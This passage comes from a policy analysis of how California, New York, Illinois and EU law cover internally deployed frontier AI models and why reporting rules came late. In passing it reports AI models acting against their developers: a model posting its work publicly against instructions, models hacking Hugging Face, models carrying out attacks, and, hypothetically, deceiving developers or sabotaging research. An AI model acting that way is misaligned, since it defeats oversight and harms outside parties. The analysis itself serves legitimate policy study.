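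Most of the other experiments measured opinions within minutes of participants reading a short text, and none measured whether a law passed sooner. If the effect of a single message fades within two months, campaigners would have to keep repeating it until a bill passes.

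## What laws require, and when they came

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has passed none. Disclosure of unreleased frontier models matters most to the argument about secrecy. The state laws require companies to tell someone outside about these models, but only in summary and in confidence. Whether the EU law requires this is disputed.

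### Confidential summaries in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about a third of what 100,000 H100 chips could perform in 90 days. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

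Companies therefore report on assessments rather than models, so a company has nothing to summarise if its staff start using a new model before anyone has assessed it. It can't put off assessments indefinitely, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, but the company writes that framework itself.

The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature but has no similar provision for the summaries, so legislators may never learn what companies have told the state about unreleased models. These limits may be one reason so few of the 2026 cases have a known date on which a company told a government.

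### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but gives officials more power. According to the final text from the New York State Senate (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any change in the three-month schedule. The office can share the summaries with other parts of government and can make rules that require more reporting. Large developers must register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. But the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only in San Francisco could argue that it did not have to report the model to New York.

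Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before final passage, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids companies from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

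An auditor could find that a company had failed to send its summaries or had broken its own framework. But the audit covers compliance with the law, and nobody has to test the model. If a company fully followed a weak framework, the auditor might have little to criticise.

### Europe's disputed rules

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software people need to use it. A company can put a system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union", which could include internal deployment. But the rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, and an unreleased model doesn't obviously qualify.

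Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think these rules cover most internally deployed models anyway. They rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through software that connects it to tools and company data, so internal deployment would usually meet this test.

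However, the same recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company might claim this exemption for a model that writes training code, but the European Commission could reply that the code is essential to the company's next product.

The Act also has two research exemptions. One covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and the other covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that neither applies to a model that staff use to speed up commercial AI development, but acknowledge these boundaries are untested. Even if they are right, engineers who use a system in San Francisco are not using it in the Union.

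Article 52 of the Act comes closest to requiring companies to announce unreleased models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, so the notice can be due before training ends. But a company that keeps a model off the European market may argue that it isn't a provider of that model under the Act.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, and Charnock and colleagues note that their model reports must describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. But according to Kwon and Casper, these detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

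| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a report on internal use** | An assessment of catastrophic risk | An assessment of catastrophic risk | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Disputed for unreleased models |
| **Who receives it** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office of the European Commission |
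| **Whether the public sees it** | No | No | No | Generally not |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

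A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single fine in California would hardly hurt it. The European law has the strictest penalty, up to $600 million for the same company, but it is the least clear about unreleased models.

### Which incidents count

California's 15-day deadline was already in force when one of OpenAI's models posted its results on GitHub, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident", which all three states define in nearly the same way. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

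OpenAI probably had no duty to report the GitHub posting, because it hurt nobody and a model that posts its work in public is disobeying instructions without obviously deceiving anyone. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from it, so OpenAI's duty would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the hacking test was designed to provoke that deception.

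A deadline wouldn't have made much difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the public the day after it identified its own models, well within even New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters probably weren't a critical safety incident, since the company found no evidence of worrying misuse. Under these definitions, officials would hear promptly about a disaster, but companies could keep quiet about many of the failures that might precede one.

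### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three weaknesses that could leave internal models without oversight.

California and New York both expect a company to review the risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so the scope of the requirement is unclear. If 50 engineers used a new model for a month to write training code, the company could call this testing rather than extensive use. The federal bill would require developers to hand over information about their models on request. It would also ban them from deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody.

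Regulators also tend to check compliance at fixed times, but an internal model can change every day. Customers want a product to stay stable, while staff can keep retraining their own model and connecting it to more tools. Suppose a company counts only changes of more than 5% on some test as significant, then makes ten changes that each raise the score by 3%. The score rises by 34% in total, but no single change is large enough to report. A quarterly summary might eventually mention the improvement, but the company decides how much detail to include.

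The third weakness is that regulators don't know what to ask about. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and would learn far more from them than from a summary. But officials would first have to know that the model exists. New York's register will list companies but not their internal models.

Kwon and Casper describe this as a circular problem, because regulators need information to establish their authority and need authority to get the information. They somewhat overstate the problem, since any official can name the leading AI companies and a project large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. A regulator with the power to demand a list of every model in internal use could start with those companies. None of the state laws clearly requires such a list, although New York's office might be able to require one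 under its rule-making power.

Other industries have stricter rules. Stix and colleagues found that American laboratories need a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services before they may possess dangerous agents such as the Ebola virus. To get one, they must submit security and safety plans. Before a chemical company tries out a new substance with a few customers, it must show the Environmental Protection Agency that the substance poses no unreasonable risk. For frontier AI, the states require companies to register or send summaries, but no official has to approve a model before staff start using it.

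Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies without endorsing any of them. Legal duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, instead of whether the company calls it research. This would target the risk well, but regulators would still rely on companies to describe the work honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but a harmless model might exceed it while a dangerous one stayed below. Regulators could also demand the test data behind each summary, though they would need secure facilities and staff able to understand the data.

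### Apollo's broader reading

Stix and colleagues were more hopeful in April 2025, when they examined whether laws and bills could apply to internal deployment. They listed 18 whose wording seemed broad enough to cover it. Several defined deploying an AI system as using it, and some explicitly included internal use. Others distinguished between selling a system and putting it into service, which suggested that a company could deploy a system without selling it.

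Only three of the 18, the EU AI Act and two Colorado laws, had been enacted by then. Stix and colleagues wanted to show that lawmakers already had suitable language to build on, and did not recommend that anyone interpret the laws so broadly.

A law can apply to internal use without addressing the dangers that worry Apollo Research. Colorado's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and Virginia's similar bill, which the governor vetoed in March 2025, concerned AI that makes important decisions about people. Stix and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI to assign tasks to its own engineers. A proposed law in Washington State could forbid the company from letting the system discriminate against any of them, but wouldn't require the company to tell anyone if the same model was secretly sabotaging research.

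California, New York and Illinois later used the opposite wording, limiting deployment to making a model available to third parties, and added separate duties for internal use. This wording makes the duty to send summaries clearer than it would be under Apollo's broad reading, but excludes internal models from the reports companies must publish at deployment.

Matteo Pistillo, who worked on Apollo's review, has since examined the European rules in more detail in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The paper leaves open whether the Act covers internal deployment. In earlier work, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues found that the Act could reasonably be read to cover it. The two views are compatible because a court could still reject a reasonable reading.

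### The record from 2023 to 2026

The American government once required companies to report on unreleased models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to inform the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before Congress had passed a similar law.

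| Date | Events in AI | Law and politics |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| October 2023 | | Biden orders developers to report on their largest training runs |
| June 2024 | | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| 29 September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| July 2025 | | The US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws |
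| 29 September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| February–March 2026 | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview, and a leak reveals it | New York narrows and postpones the RAISE Act |
| 6 July 2026 | | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses three attacks by its own models | |
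| 29 September 2026 | | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 24 November 2026 | Axios reports employees' fears about unreleased models | Senators call for safeguards or a pause |

Lawmakers also built delays into the laws. The RAISE Act was originally due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, in about March 2026. Amendments delayed it to January 2027, so it was not in force during the summer's incidents. In Illinois, the audit requirement for companies starts almost 18 months after the signing of SB 315. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 22-fold in that time.

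Lawmakers can give companies time to prepare for a law without doubting AGI. New York also has to set up the office that receives its reports before reporting can start. But neither reason explains why California could start its reporting rules about three months after SB 53 was signed, while New York needed a year.

### The reasons politicians gave

The veto of SB 1047 is the best-known case of a state rejecting frontier AI regulation. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a large model down completely before they began training it. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, critics thought the bill heavy-handed.

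In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and didn't consider whether people were using a model in a risky setting. He feared that the bill would give the public false confidence and hold back innovation, and he wanted rules based on more evidence.

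Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models, so his objection to that approach can't have been decisive. SB 53 requires much less of companies than the earlier bill, since it doesn't require a shutdown switch. A group of experts had also reported to the governor on frontier AI in the meantime, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopted key parts of their advice. The change is consistent with worries about innovation, pressure from industry or a wish for better evidence, but it gives little support to the idea that Newsom had disbelieved in the risk and then changed his mind.

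Disbelief played some part in the debate over SB 1047. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, opposed the bill and dismissed fears of existential risk. OpenAI also opposed it, but argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. A governor could have rejected LeCun's view and still vetoed the bill for OpenAI's reason.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). More detail would have addressed that complaint, but the amendments also weakened the law. The version she signed in December required an annual independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains, and the final version does not.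 Removing that requirement suggests more concern about the burden on companies, or about making New York stricter than California, than about clear wording.

A congressional hearing provides better evidence about competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where members of both parties took advanced AI very seriously. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wanted a law requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. Representative Dusty Johnson said that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention". But the hearing focused on beating China, and people who believe AGI is coming may want to build it first.

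At the same time, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Technology groups lobbied hard for it. American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements. Supporters wanted to tie the ban to federal money for broadband, so that states which regulated AI would lose their share of a new $500 million fund. Several Republican senators and the Republican governor of Arkansas, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, objected. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

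That vote shows that heavy lobbying can fail, and that many politicians who disagree about AI can unite to defend the power of states to regulate it. Some of the 99 senators wanted to protect children or local industries, and others thought that Washington shouldn't overrule the states, so the vote isn't evidence that all of them believed in AGI.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration later published a policy framework that called for overriding state laws, including those on AI development. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump would need the courts or Congress for that. According to the National Law Review, Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after his order.

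If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no American law would explicitly require companies to report on the risks of internal use. The dispute over who should regulate AI could therefore increase secrecy even if everyone involved thought AGI was near.

### Is disbelief hiding behind the other reasons?

Politicians may not give their real reasons. A governor who privately considers AGI science fiction might talk about innovation instead, because this offends fewer people. The two reasons can also overlap, because the less likely a governor thinks a catastrophe is, the less innovation she will give up to prevent one. She could honestly cite innovation, even though she would decide differently if she thought the danger was greater.

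The Trump administration provides the strongest evidence that disbelief obstructs oversight. Its advisers Sacks and Krishnan dismissed fears of imminent AGI. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A few sceptics in the White House can delay federal regulation even if most voters and many legislators disagree with them.

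Disbelief does much less to explain why states acted and Congress did not, since state and federal legislators could read the same news about AI. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five, according to Airia (2026), a company that sells AI governance software. California's legislature passed SB 53 by votes of 29 to eight and 45 to seven, and listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among its reasons for the law.

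Support in Illinois came from both parties, so partisan disagreement about the danger doesn't fully explain the difference. A state legislature can also pass a bill without agreeing on national policy towards China or settling whether federal law should override its own. These differences fit the rival explanations better than disbelief. But the state laws mostly require paperwork from a few very large companies, and a legislator who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still vote for that. The large majorities therefore don't prove that state legislators expect AGI.

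The rival explanations are hard to separate. A company that lobbies against a bill will warn about China, innovation and conflicting state rules, so a politician who repeats those warnings may have been persuaded by the lobbying or may have already believed them. The timing of the amendments can't show which is true either. Drafts of the bills, records of meetings with companies, and private surveys of legislators' beliefs taken before each vote would help.

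Secrecy probably influenced what the laws contain more than when they passed. California's legislators acted without waiting to learn what companies had inside their laboratories. They complained that some developers reported too little, and made reporting the law's main requirement. They also left most of the responsibility for safety with the companies. They might have demanded more if they had known about specific dangers in unreleased models.

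### After the attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 had not produced a binding federal law by 4 December. The three state laws can't be a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Illinois's governor signed the last of them on 6 July according to Skadden, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Commission's power to fine AI companies took effect in August, but the EU had set that date two years earlier.

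On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it dealt with companies' internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. These subjects overlap with the Illinois audit, but a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

The accord is also evidence about disbelief. By putting "Super Intelligence" in the title, the White House showed that it no longer treated the idea as a fantasy, at least in public, yet it still preferred a promise to a law. The title may have been mostly for show, but if it did reflect a change of mind, believing in very advanced AI wasn't enough to make the administration support binding rules.

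Members of Congress have written to Anthropic, proposed protection for whistleblowers and drafted a bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Axios report in November brought new demands for action, but neither proposal had become law by early December. The incidents may still lead to legislation. After the sulfanilamide deaths in the autumn of 1937, Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law. If it moved at the same speed after the attack on Hugging Face, it would pass an AI law in about March 2027.
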